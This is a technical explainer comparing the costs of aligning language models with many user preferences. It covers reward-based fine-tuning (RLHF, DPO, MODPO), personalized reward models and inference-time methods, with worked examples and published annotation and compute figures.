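# The cost of aligning language models with many different preferences: reward-based fine-tuning and inference-time methods compared

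## What is compared and how its cost is counted

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software draws one. After the first stage of training, on a large body of text, the model's output is a plausible continuation of a document but often a poor answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which correctly completes a sentence about the American president in 2006 but then continues with senators, governors and executive orders. Preference alignment is the later work of making responses suit their readers.

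Developers have two broad ways to align a language model with people's different preferences. They can fine-tune the model, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its output), usually using a reward model, a second model that scores how good a response is. Or they can leave the weights alone and adjust the output while the model generates it. Fine-tuning requires preference judgments and training runs, while adjusting the output takes extra computation for every response and often requires a reward model too.

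Suppose a doctor and a father reading with his ten-year-old both ask, "How do vaccines work?" The doctor wants three sentences at the level of a journal abstract, while the father wants a full page in plain words with no step left out. Both want a correct and helpful answer, but no single text will suit them both. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studies such conflicts along three dimensions: expertise (an elementary school student or a PhD student as the reader), informativeness (concise or very full) and style (friendly or unfriendly). The doctor and the father differ on the first two.

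### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the established way to fit a model to preferences. It is now one part of a longer training sequence that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. According to Lambert, RLHF mostly affects style (tone, length and format), which is where users like the doctor and the father differ. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account of RLHF's steps.

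Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. The product is the reference policy, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$; "policy" is the field's word for the language model that writes the responses. This policy then produces two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to each prompt $x$, and a labeler picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired choices, connects these picks to a hidden score $r$:

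$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters. At a gap of 0, the labeler is equally likely to pick either response. At a gap of 1, the labeler picks the higher-scoring response 73 percent of the time, and at a gap of 2, 88 percent. The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed picks as probable as possible.

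In the last step the policy $\pi$ trains to score well, under a penalty for leaving the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. A reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may drift to odd texts that the reward model wrongly scores highly, or collapse onto one high-scoring answer. The usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples responses, scores them, adjusts the policy's weights slightly and repeats.

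This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ only rescales the results so that they sum to one. An extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 7.4 when $\beta = 0.5$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. Nobody can apply the formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the formula depends only on the reference policy and the reward, so both families of methods can try to approximate the best policy, $\pi^*$. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that its output approximates $\pi^*$. Guided decoding keeps the weights fixed and approximates $\pi^*$ by using a second signal to change the next-token probabilities during generation.

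Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so the policy can be trained directly on the comparisons. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, but it still needs comparisons.

### One reward for people who disagree

All of this assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single score. Suppose instead that 70 percent of labelers share the father's taste and choose the long simple answer nine times in ten, while 30 percent share the doctor's and choose it one time in ten. In the pooled data, the long answer wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 percent of comparisons. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single reward fitted to such data converges on this mixture, weighted by group size. To reproduce 66 percent, the reward model needs a gap of ln(0.66/0.34), about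 0.66, in favor of the long answer. The true gap is 2.20 for the majority and −2.20 for the minority, so the fitted gap is too small for the majority and has the wrong sign for the minority.

Policy training then amplifies the error. If the reference policy writes both kinds of answer equally often, the doctor gets the long answer, the children's page, 79 percent of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.9 percent of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. If the groups were the same size, the reward gap would be zero and the comparisons would carry no signal about length. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses this equal-size case to introduce the problem.

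Small experiments show the same pattern. Chakraborty and colleagues built a dataset from film reviews in which a majority cared about positive sentiment and a minority about brevity; the aligned model wrote very positive text and ignored brevity. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups, who liked concise, detailed or technical answers. A single pooled reward model matched the preferences of the best-served group on 56.2 percent of comparisons and those of the other two on 40 to 41 percent. Separate reward models for three clusters of comparisons raised these figures to between 63.5 and 73.1 percent. The simulation illustrates the problem but does not measure any real system, because it used 971 comparisons and a very simple reward model, and its pooled accuracy was 46.9 percent, below the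 50 percent expected from guessing.

More data of the same kind does not help, because a comparison records which response won and not how much the difference mattered to the user. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled comparisons rank responses by Borda count, the average probability of beating the alternatives, and not by average utility, the average benefit to users. Their example is a college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. If including the information lowered the benefit by one unit for 80 percent of users and raised it by ten units for the other 20 percent, the average effect would be a gain of 1.2 units, but four in five users would still prefer the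 response without it. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) tries to recover the missing information from the time each labeler took to choose.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility when disagreement behaves like random noise with the same distribution for every response. The harm from averaging comes from systematic differences in taste, like those between the doctor and the father.

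*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case over possible populations. Its bounds depend on $s$, which measures how strictly each person's choices follow their utilities. When every user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly $s/2$. For RLHF and DPO, distortion is at least about $s$ without the penalty for leaving the reference policy, and it can grow exponentially in $s$ when the policy must stay close to the reference. These bounds come from worst cases over constructed populations, so they show what pooled training cannot guarantee, not how much a typical user loses.

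Even a perfect average of people's preferences would give the doctor and the father the same page. A deployed assistant usually has more information about its users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that account-based services hold custom instructions, settings and memory, so one policy can respond differently to different people. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes the reward in this case as $r(x, y, u)$, with the user $u$ as a third input.

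### Objectives, preference settings and users

Learning $r(x, y, u)$ separately for every user would take far more feedback than most users ever give. Many methods therefore describe a user by a few numbers. An objective is one dimension of preference, such as helpfulness or humor, with its own score $r_i$; $M$ stands for the number of objectives. A weight vector $w$ holds one number per objective, summing to one, and records how much a user cares about each. The user's reward is then the weighted sum

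$$R_w(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_M r_M(x,y)$$

If the objectives are expert, simple, concise and detailed, in that order, the doctor's weights could be (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) and the father's (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5). The number of objectives, $M$, depends partly on how preferences are encoded. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets each weight run from −1 to 1, so a negative value on "detailed" expresses a wish for brevity, and two dimensions can replace the four objectives above.

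A preference setting is one weight vector, or one combination of traits, that the system must serve, and $N$ is the number of settings. $N$ can far exceed $M$, the number of objectives. Jang and colleagues used three dimensions with two poles each, which gives six objectives and eight combinations. Ten such dimensions would give 20 objectives and 1,024 combinations. Finer weights also increase the number of settings. In steps of 0.1, two objectives allow 11 weight vectors, three allow 66 and five allow 1,001.

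The number of users is another separate count. Eight settings may serve eight people or eight million, if each person finds one of the settings acceptable. One person may also need several settings. Xie and colleagues point out that the same person can want different responses at different times, and Guan and colleagues give the example of someone who likes a professional tone in technical discussions and an empathetic one in casual talk. Some wishes fit none of the $M$ objectives, such as a father's wish to get every explanation as a bedtime story. This is an unseen preference if the method had neither training data nor a reward signal for it.

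A method's cost may grow with the number of objectives, settings or users. In the three-dimension example with a million users, training once per objective takes six runs, once per setting takes eight, and once per user takes a million.

### Four costs

| Cost | What to count | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation | Comparisons or other judgments, from people or from an AI model | Before training, and again for new objectives that need data |
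| Training | Runs that update a policy, a reward model or an adapter (a small set of added weights) | Once per run, and again when the base model changes |
| Storage | Weights and user records that must stay available | For as long as the service runs |
| Inference | Forward passes per generated token, and the size of the model that makes them | On every response |

A model can do the annotation instead of people. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4 choose between responses to 10,000 prompts, one preference at a time, so they paid for model calls rather than wages. Data from real users is harder to replace, and each user supplies little of it. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites a January 2024 dataset from the public comparison site LM Arena, in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average.

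According to Lambert, RLHF takes much more compute, data and time than fine-tuning on example answers. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this partly to RLHF training several language models and sampling from the policy throughout training. A policy with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes 14 gigabytes of storage, so eight full copies take 112 gigabytes, while an adapter needs only a small fraction of the space of one copy.

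The unit for inference is the forward pass, one run of a model over its input to get scores or next-token probabilities. Ordinary generation needs one pass of the policy per token. Running a second policy of the same size at each step doubles that. In guided decoding, a reward model, value model or classifier supplies the signal. This guide model adds more passes, perhaps ten at each step if it must score ten candidate tokens. A small model uses much less compute per pass than a large one, so comparing methods only by their number of passes can be misleading. Longer prompts also add compute, because the model has to process them before it generates anything.

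### The claim under test

*Persona-judge* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a decoding method that needs no reward model. It argues that earlier methods depend on a reward signal and extra annotation, which limits their "scalability and adaptability to diverse human values". Policy training also requires good preference datasets, which are hard to construct, and computation for optimization. The paper also criticizes methods that leave the policy unchanged, because many of them still need outside feedback, additional trained models and preferences fixed in advance. It considers having enough data to train a model for each unique preference ideal but "clearly impractical".

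That last point is hard to dispute, but it concerns costs that grow with the number of users or unique preferences. Once trained, a reward model for conciseness can score responses for everyone who cares about conciseness, however much weight they give it. A method that relies on reward signals therefore needs new data for every objective that the existing reward models miss, but not necessarily for every user. The criticism is also mainly about annotation and training rather than inference.

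Personalized methods differ in which of the four costs they cut. Jang and colleagues train one policy per objective and merge the weights on request. This avoids a separate training run for each combination of objectives, but each objective still needs annotation and every trained policy must be stored. Guided decoding avoids training the policy, but Xie and colleagues observe that it depends on reward or value models trained beforehand, and that scoring in real time often adds significant computation. Prompts that state the preference need no training of any kind, but they lengthen the input and take up space in a limited context. Here, "training-free" means that a method does not train the policy, though it may still depend on a guide model trained on annotated comparisons.

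## Preference data and reward models for many values and many users

Developers usually have to pay for the judgments used to train a reward model, whether they fine-tune a policy or guide its decoding. A new objective tends to need its own labels, because data on which answers people found more helpful contains little information about which ones were funnier. A new user has not yet provided any judgments.

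### Labels for a new objective

Meta used more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, while *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used 10,681 prompts with two responses each. A reward model based on Llama 3 70B and trained on the HelpSteer2 data scored 88.8 percent on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses. The same base model scored 73.9 percent after training on HH-RLHF, an older dataset with 169,352 comparisons. Better labels and newer responses can evidently make up for having far fewer comparisons.

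HelpSteer2 has only 21,362 responses, but it took a lot of work to make. About 1,000 annotators rated responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with at least three annotators for each response. The team and its vendor then discarded about half of all annotations. Three retained annotations per response make about 64,000, so the annotators must have produced roughly 128,000.

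Each annotator rated all five attributes after one reading, and one reward model outputs all five scores. Labeling five objectives this way costs much less than collecting five separate datasets, as long as the developers choose the objectives before annotation starts. If they want to add a humor score a year later, annotators have to read all the responses again. Correctness ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, so a separate correctness score would add little. Verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so developers could not infer what length a reader prefers from helpfulness ratings.

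Wang and colleagues also dropped the roughly 10 percent of samples on which annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. They acknowledged that such differences can reflect individual preference. Dropping them makes sense for a single shared reward, but it removes some of the most useful evidence for a personalized one.

Comparisons also give no information about any objective on which the candidate responses do not differ. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested 21 language models on everyday prompts. When a model wrote four responses independently, at least one expressed traditional rather than secular values in only 15 percent of cases, averaged across models. A religious user who would have preferred such a response usually could not pick one. Asking the model to write four responses together "that represent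 diverse values" raised the figure to 60 percent.

The difference carried over to training. The researchers used several methods to steer Llama models toward particular values. Models fine-tuned on independently written candidates beat the originals about as often as chance would predict. Those fine-tuned on deliberately varied candidates from one model won about 70 to 90 percent of the time, and drawing candidates from all 21 models worked much less well. Paying for more comparisons between similar responses would probably not have helped.

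### The price of a comparison

The cost of a human comparison depends mostly on how long it takes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult query. Zhang, Milli and colleagues paid $28 to $90 an hour for their dataset, Community Alignment. At those wages, a 419-second comparison costs between $3.26 and $10.48.

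Other published estimates span a similar range. Lambert puts a human preference label at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) repeats an estimate of about $8 million for Llama 2's preference data, or at most $8 per comparison. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) uses a per-word rate from Google Cloud to estimate that it costs $0.67 for a person to choose between two summaries of a Reddit post, excluding the cost of training annotators. The same paper puts a label from GPT-4 at $0.06.

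Suppose each preference needs 10,000 comparisons, about the size of HelpSteer2, and developers label every preference separately. At the prices in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the totals are:

| Separately labeled preferences | Comparisons | People, at $0.67 each | AI model, at $0.06 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $6,700 | $600 |
| 10 | 100,000 | $67,000 | $6,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 million | $6.7 million | $600,000 |

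The price gap between human and AI labels has since widened. At $3.26 per comparison, the human labels for 1,000 preferences would cost $32.6 million. Lambert puts an AI label at under one cent, which would bring the AI total below $100,000. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), GPT-5.2 labeled 25,974 comments for hate speech for $28, about a tenth of a cent each, while human labels cost 8.3 cents each. Judging a short comment takes much less reading than comparing two responses, so the ratio of human to AI prices is more informative than the prices.

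If the 1,000 preferences belong to 1,000 individual people, the main obstacle is each user's time rather than money. Only the user can supply the comparisons, and at 419 seconds each, 10,000 of them take 1,164 hours, more than half a working year. Better annotation methods reduce this time, but not by enough. In the text-span study, annotators also marked the passages they disliked, and each marked passage produced an extra synthetic training pair. The full procedure took 455 seconds and yielded 10.4 pairs on average, or about 44 seconds per pair. At that rate, 10,000 pairs would still take about 120 hours.

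### How much one person supplies

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. The participants held 8,011 conversations, mostly about values and controversial subjects, and scored 68,371 responses. Each earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, so paying them all cost about £15,750 before fees, or 23 pence per scored response. The median participant supplied 19 comparisons.

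Community Alignment is larger than PRISM and has more data per person. Its 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons, 66 percent of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same responses. The median annotator supplied 67 comparisons. Although these annotators were paid, it would take about 150 of them, or more than 500 PRISM participants, to produce 10,000 comparisons.

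Asking people for their weights directly would be much cheaper, but the weights they state may well be wrong. Before the PRISM conversations started, participants rated how important various qualities were to them, and these ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular responses. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain some of the mismatch.

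The PRISM survey helps show where personalization is worthwhile. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 on average, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They rated the importance of matching the user's own values at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. A single shared weight would therefore suit most people for factuality but far fewer for value alignment.

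### Rewards built from shared components

Xie and colleagues describe a remedy for sparse feedback that recommender systems also use, which is to pool data from people with similar tastes. Several personalized reward models develop this idea by writing each user's reward as a weighted sum of components that all users share:

$$r_u(x,y) = \lambda_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + \lambda_{u,J}\,\phi_J(x,y)$$

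Here $\phi_1$ to $\phi_J$ are the shared components, and $\lambda_u$ is the list of weights for user $u$. The formula resembles the weighted sum of objectives, $R_w$, but in that sum each named objective, such as humor, needs its own labels. Training finds the unnamed components $\phi_j$ from everybody's ordinary comparisons, as long as the dataset records who made each one. This avoids labeling every objective separately but still requires a large pool of comparisons from many people.

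PAL, *LoRe* (2025) and PReF, a method by Shenfeld and colleagues, use this structure. PAL describes each user as a mixture of a few prototypes, so the weights are positive and sum to one. LoRe and PReF use more general components.

Suppose there are two components, one that rises with simplicity and one with length. The doctor who asked about vaccines makes 20 comparisons. In ten of them, the responses differ only in simplicity, by one unit, and the doctor picks the simpler one twice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the weight on simplicity that best fits these choices is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. In the other ten, the responses differ only in length, also by one unit, and the doctor picks the longer one three times, so the best-fitting weight on length is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85.

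We can use these two numbers to compare any pair of responses. If response A is one unit simpler than B and two units shorter, the reward gap is (−1.39)(1) + (−0.85)(−2) = 0.31, so the model predicts that the doctor will pick A 58 percent of the time. Estimating the two numbers took twenty comparisons, while training a separate reward model for the doctor would take thousands.

The estimate is fragile, however. If the doctor had picked the simpler response three times instead of twice, the weight on simplicity would have been −0.85. If the doctor had never picked it, the best-fitting weight would have been minus infinity. With so little data, the result depends heavily on where the fitting starts and how far the weight can move from there.

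### Rewards that read a user's history

Variational preference learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, takes a different approach. An encoder, a network that turns data into a short list of numbers, reads the user's past comparisons and produces a vector $z_u$. The reward model then takes this vector as an extra input:

$$r_u(x,y) = r(x,\, y,\, z_u)$$

The vector is a latent variable, meaning that the model infers it and nobody observes it directly. Adding a new user requires running the encoder but no training. Group preference optimization (GPO) also avoids training for each user. Its transformer takes earlier preference pairs and a new pair as input and predicts the choice in the new pair.

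Neither method adds trained weights when users join, but both require storing each user's comparisons or the vector computed from them. The reward model also has more to process. Both methods therefore replace some training with extra storage and computation at inference.

### Learning where to start

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the fragile fit with meta reward modeling (MRM), which keeps the weighted sum but learns a good starting point for the weights. During training, MRM takes one user at a time and splits that person's comparisons into 10 percent for fitting and 90 percent for checking. It starts from the shared weights, makes one small adjustment using the first part and measures the error on the second. Training then changes the shared starting point and the components to reduce the error that remains after this single adjustment. Users with large errors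 have more influence on these changes.

MRM adapts to a new user through the same brief adjustment. In the two-component version tested, it stores two weights per person, or about 8 megabytes for a million users at four bytes per weight. However, MRM gets its numerical description of each response from Skywork-Reward, an existing reward model, so it also relies on the preference data used to train that model.

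The researchers tested the methods on PRISM and on a set of Reddit summaries with 40 heavy annotators. For the summaries, they limited training to 100 comparisons from each user in the training group and 50 from each new user. The accuracy figures below are for new users:

| Method | Trained parameters as users are added | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | Constant | 64.2% | 67.8% |
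| PAL | Linear growth | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | Linear growth | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| GPO | Constant | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| VPL | Constant | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| MRM | Slow growth, lowest total | 64.9% | 69.0% |

The most important result is in the first row, where a single Bradley-Terry model that ignores who is asking matched or beat every personalized method in the table on PRISM except MRM, which led by 0.7 points. MRM reached 65.2 percent with a newer version of Skywork-Reward, but the table uses the version that most of the other methods used. *LoRe* claims to adapt better to unseen users than earlier methods and to remain effective as the number of users grows. The Reddit results give that some support, but the PRISM results, which cover many more users with far less data from each, do not.

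A reward model's average accuracy can hide poor accuracy for some users. For the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, even MRM was right only 37.9 percent of the time, worse than guessing. Much of this may be luck. If each user has about ten test comparisons and a model is 65 percent accurate for everyone, the lowest tenth would score about 37 percent by chance alone. With so few comparisons per person, it is hard to tell whether personalization has worked for a given user.

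Cai and colleagues did not use their rewards to generate any text, and accuracy on comparisons is a poor predictor of the quality of generated responses. Their experiment does show that each user can require very few resources, but about ten comparisons per user bring very little benefit.

Reward models can predict preferences somewhat better from the same feedback if they use more computation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, trained a reward model that writes a description of the user and a scoring guide before it scores a response. It does this several times, adds scores based on similar users' histories and averages the results. The repeated scoring improved accuracy by about 3 percent. The method can also use data from similar people to score responses for a new user. However, each score requires generating several passages of text, while an ordinary reward model needs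 a single forward pass.

### When pooling users is enough

All the shared-component methods assume that the pooled comparisons are sufficient to identify the components. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, gives a condition for this, called user diversity. The users' weight vectors must together cover every direction that could change somebody's best response. It is enough that the following matrix, an average over users, has full rank:

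$$G = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\lambda_u \lambda_u^{\top}\big] \succ 0$$

Preference data from users who disagree may still not separate simplicity from length. Suppose the doctor's weights on simplicity and length are (−1.39, −0.85) and the father's are (1.39, 0.85). They disagree about every pair of responses, but their weight vectors lie on the same line, so their choices reveal only one combined score for the two features. A third user with weights (1, −1), who likes simple, short answers, provides the second direction needed to separate them.

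Kang measures failure by regret, the reward a user loses when the system's top-ranked response is not the user's true favorite. When users are diverse, a simple learner that refits its model after every comparison keeps its total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. For a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to reduce the expected regret to $\varepsilon$ grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so each tenfold reduction takes the same number of additional comparisons. At a rate of $1/\varepsilon$, each tenfold reduction would require ten times as many comparisons in total.

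Without user diversity, every learner in a broad class has total regret that grows at least as fast as $\log T$, where $T$ is the number of interactions. This bound grows slowly, since $\log T$ only doubles between a thousand interactions and a million. It implies that the system keeps making mistakes indefinitely, but not that it makes many.

The result also assumes that the class of possible reward models is compact and that there is a fixed minimum gap between each user's best and second-best response. The second assumption rules out near ties, which are common in text. As stated in the theorem, the bound for fixed datasets uses only these two assumptions, not diversity. The proof for the continuing learner relies on a similar loss gap, so it is unclear how much diversity adds once the other assumptions hold.

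Kang's evidence comes from simulations. In the main simulation, ten users made choices over 400,000 rounds, and total regret had flattened within the first 200,000. By then each user had made about 20,000 comparisons, roughly a thousand times the PRISM median. The theorem shows why a varied pool of users helps, but it gives no practical estimate of how many comparisons a new user must make.

### Labels written by AI models

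The main way to reduce annotation costs is to have AI models label the data. How well this works depends on the question they are given.

AI models label preferences well when the question names a value. Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave GPT-4o pairs of responses and asked which one better fitted a stated value. On 120 hand-labeled comparisons, it was right 85.8 percent of the time for secular against traditional values and 78.3 percent for self-expression against survival, a contrast between personal autonomy and security. When developers can describe an objective in a sentence, AI labels can therefore replace most human labels at a small fraction of the price.

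They also do fairly well at judging which response is better in general. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), GPT-3.5 agreed with human labels on 60 to 72 percent of comparisons, depending on the task, while human annotators agreed with one another on 62 to 70 percent. About 50,000 AI labels cost $100. This shows that an AI model can stand in for a typical annotator, but the doctor and the father are not typical, and agreement with the majority would hide the differences between them.

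*HRLAIF* (2024) found that labels from GPT-3.5 were much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. A multi-stage procedure improved overall accuracy by 9.75 percent and raised the price of labeling a prompt with nine responses only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35, while three human annotators cost ¥6.3 for a single pair. Some researchers use AI labels mainly to save money, even where the labels are good. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which studies how to choose the response pairs most worth labeling, used an AI judge to make its experiments affordable and says that it does not aim to fully replace human judgments.

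The closest test on individuals is of SynthesizeMe, one of the methods that Cai and colleagues compared with MRM. A language model reads a user's past comparisons, writes a description of that person and then judges new pairs as that person would. On new PRISM users, it correctly predicted 63.4 percent of choices without fine-tuning and 64.5 percent with it, compared with 64.2 percent for the single reward model for everyone. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might infer more from the same history. But SynthesizeMe shares a problem with every other personalized reward model, which is that a handful of choices contains little information about a person.

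Users can avoid this by writing down what they want. If the father describes the kind of page he likes, an AI judge can use that description to label 10,000 pairs for less than $100 at Lambert's price, and he doesn't have to compare any himself. The labels will be only as good as his description, and the PRISM survey gives some reason to doubt that people describe their own preferences accurately.

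## Training policies for many preferences

A reward model can score a response for conciseness, but a user who wants concise answers still needs a policy that writes them. Developers can train a separate policy for every preference setting, in which case the number of training runs grows with the number of settings, $N$. They can also train one expert per objective and merge the experts afterward, so that the number of runs grows with the number of objectives, $M$. Or they can train a single policy that takes the user's weights as part of its input, which needs one run.

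### How many settings there are

Suppose we divide the total weight of 1 into $H$ equal units and distribute them among $M$ objectives. The number of possible weight vectors is

$$N = \binom{H+M-1}{M-1}$$

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, measured the cost of training one policy per weight vector. With two objectives and steps of 0.1 ($H = 10$), eleven runs took 101.94 GPU hours on A100 processors, or 9.27 hours per run. A GPU hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. The base model was LLaMA-2-7B, which is small and old by current standards, and each run trained only an adapter. At the same rate, more objectives would cost:

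| Objectives | Weight vectors in steps of 0.1 | GPU hours at 9.27 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 102 |
| 3 | 66 | 612 |
| 5 | 1,001 | about 9,300 |
| 10 | 92,378 | about 856,000 |

A single processor would need almost 98 years to do the training in the last row. This estimate is optimistic, because ten objectives would normally require ten reward models to score every response.

Combinations of yes-or-no traits multiply just as fast, since $d$ traits have $2^d$ combinations, or 1,048,576 for twenty traits. However, traits often come in opposing pairs that nobody requests together, like "simple" and "expert". If the twenty traits form ten such pairs and each user picks one trait from each pair, only 1,024 combinations remain.

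Developers can also skip some weight vectors because neighboring ones often produce nearly the same policy. How often depends on $\beta$, the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy writes long and short answers equally often. One objective scores the long answer a point higher, and the other scores the short answer a point higher. If $w$ is the weight on the first objective, the reward gap in favor of the long answer is $2w - 1$, and the best policy writes the long answer with probability

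$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2w-1)/\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, raising $w$ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases this probability from 50 to 88 percent, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 adds only a quarter of a percentage point. Developers could drop several settings of $w$ at either end but would want extra ones near the middle. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability rises gradually, from 50 percent at equal weights to 60 percent at $w = 0.6$ and 88 percent at $w = 1$.

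This helps explain why researchers disagree about how fine the grid should be. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) cite an earlier warning that minor variations in preference "may result in significant changes in the solution" and conclude that training one policy per setting requires a fine grid. In the example above, a fine grid is needed in the middle but not at the ends, and developers can't know in advance where small changes in preference will matter.

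Developers can check whether two objectives conflict. Lee and colleagues had pairs of reward models score the same responses from a model trained for neither objective. The helpfulness and harmlessness models ranked two responses in the same order only 26 percent of the time, so improving one usually worsens the other. For the quality and faithfulness of summaries, agreement was 44 percent, close to the 50 percent expected of unrelated scores. With a different quality model, which agreed with the faithfulness model about as often, even policies trained separately for each setting differed only slightly. A developer who ran this inexpensive check first could avoid most of those training runs.

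### One training run per setting

Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) is the most direct design. Developers train a reward model for each objective, choose a weight vector $w$ and run ordinary RLHF on the weighted sum $R_w$. They repeat the RLHF run for every other weight vector. Annotation grows with $M$, while policy training and storage grow with $N$. Inference takes no more compute than usual, since each user gets one ordinary policy. Researchers often compare the quality of less resource-intensive methods against MORLHF because it optimizes each policy for the exact weights it will be used with.

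*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), an extension of DPO that takes less compute per training run. DPO can't optimize a weighted sum of objectives on its own, because each comparison was made on only one objective. MODPO uses reward models to provide information about the others.

The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy, $\pi_w$, under the combined reward. Solving that formula for a single objective $k$ gives

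$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\beta \log\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \sum_{i \neq k} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big]$$

The comparisons for objective $k$ depend only on the difference in $r_k$ between two responses, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels out. Let $y^+$ be the response that the labeler preferred on objective $k$ and $y^-$ the other one. Let $\Delta$ be how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of $y^+$ than that of $y^-$, relative to the reference policy. MODPO then minimizes

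$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\Big(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\beta\,\Delta - \sum_{i \neq k} w_i \big(r_i(x,y^+) - r_i(x,y^-)\big)\Big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With a single objective this is the ordinary DPO loss. The sum is a margin that corrects for the other objectives.

For example, suppose response A is better than B by one point of helpfulness but worse by 1.5 points of harmlessness. With equal weights, the combined reward favors B by 0.25. Ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons would make A more likely. In MODPO, the margin adds 1.5 to the value inside $\sigma$, which more than accounts for the labelers' preference for A. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the odds of A over B have fallen by a factor of about 12, which matches the formula for the best policy at a reward gap of −0.25.

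Training one policy with MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours on a safety task and 9.4 on long-form question answering, compared with 13.8 and 34.0 with MORLHF. These figures are for training adapters on A100s, using models with about 7 billion weights. MODPO is faster because it doesn't sample responses during training and needs no value model, the extra network that PPO uses to estimate future reward. MODPO's policies traded off helpfulness and harmlessness about as well as MORLHF's, and they did better on the long answers. However, the evaluation used only reward models and GPT models, with no human ratings.

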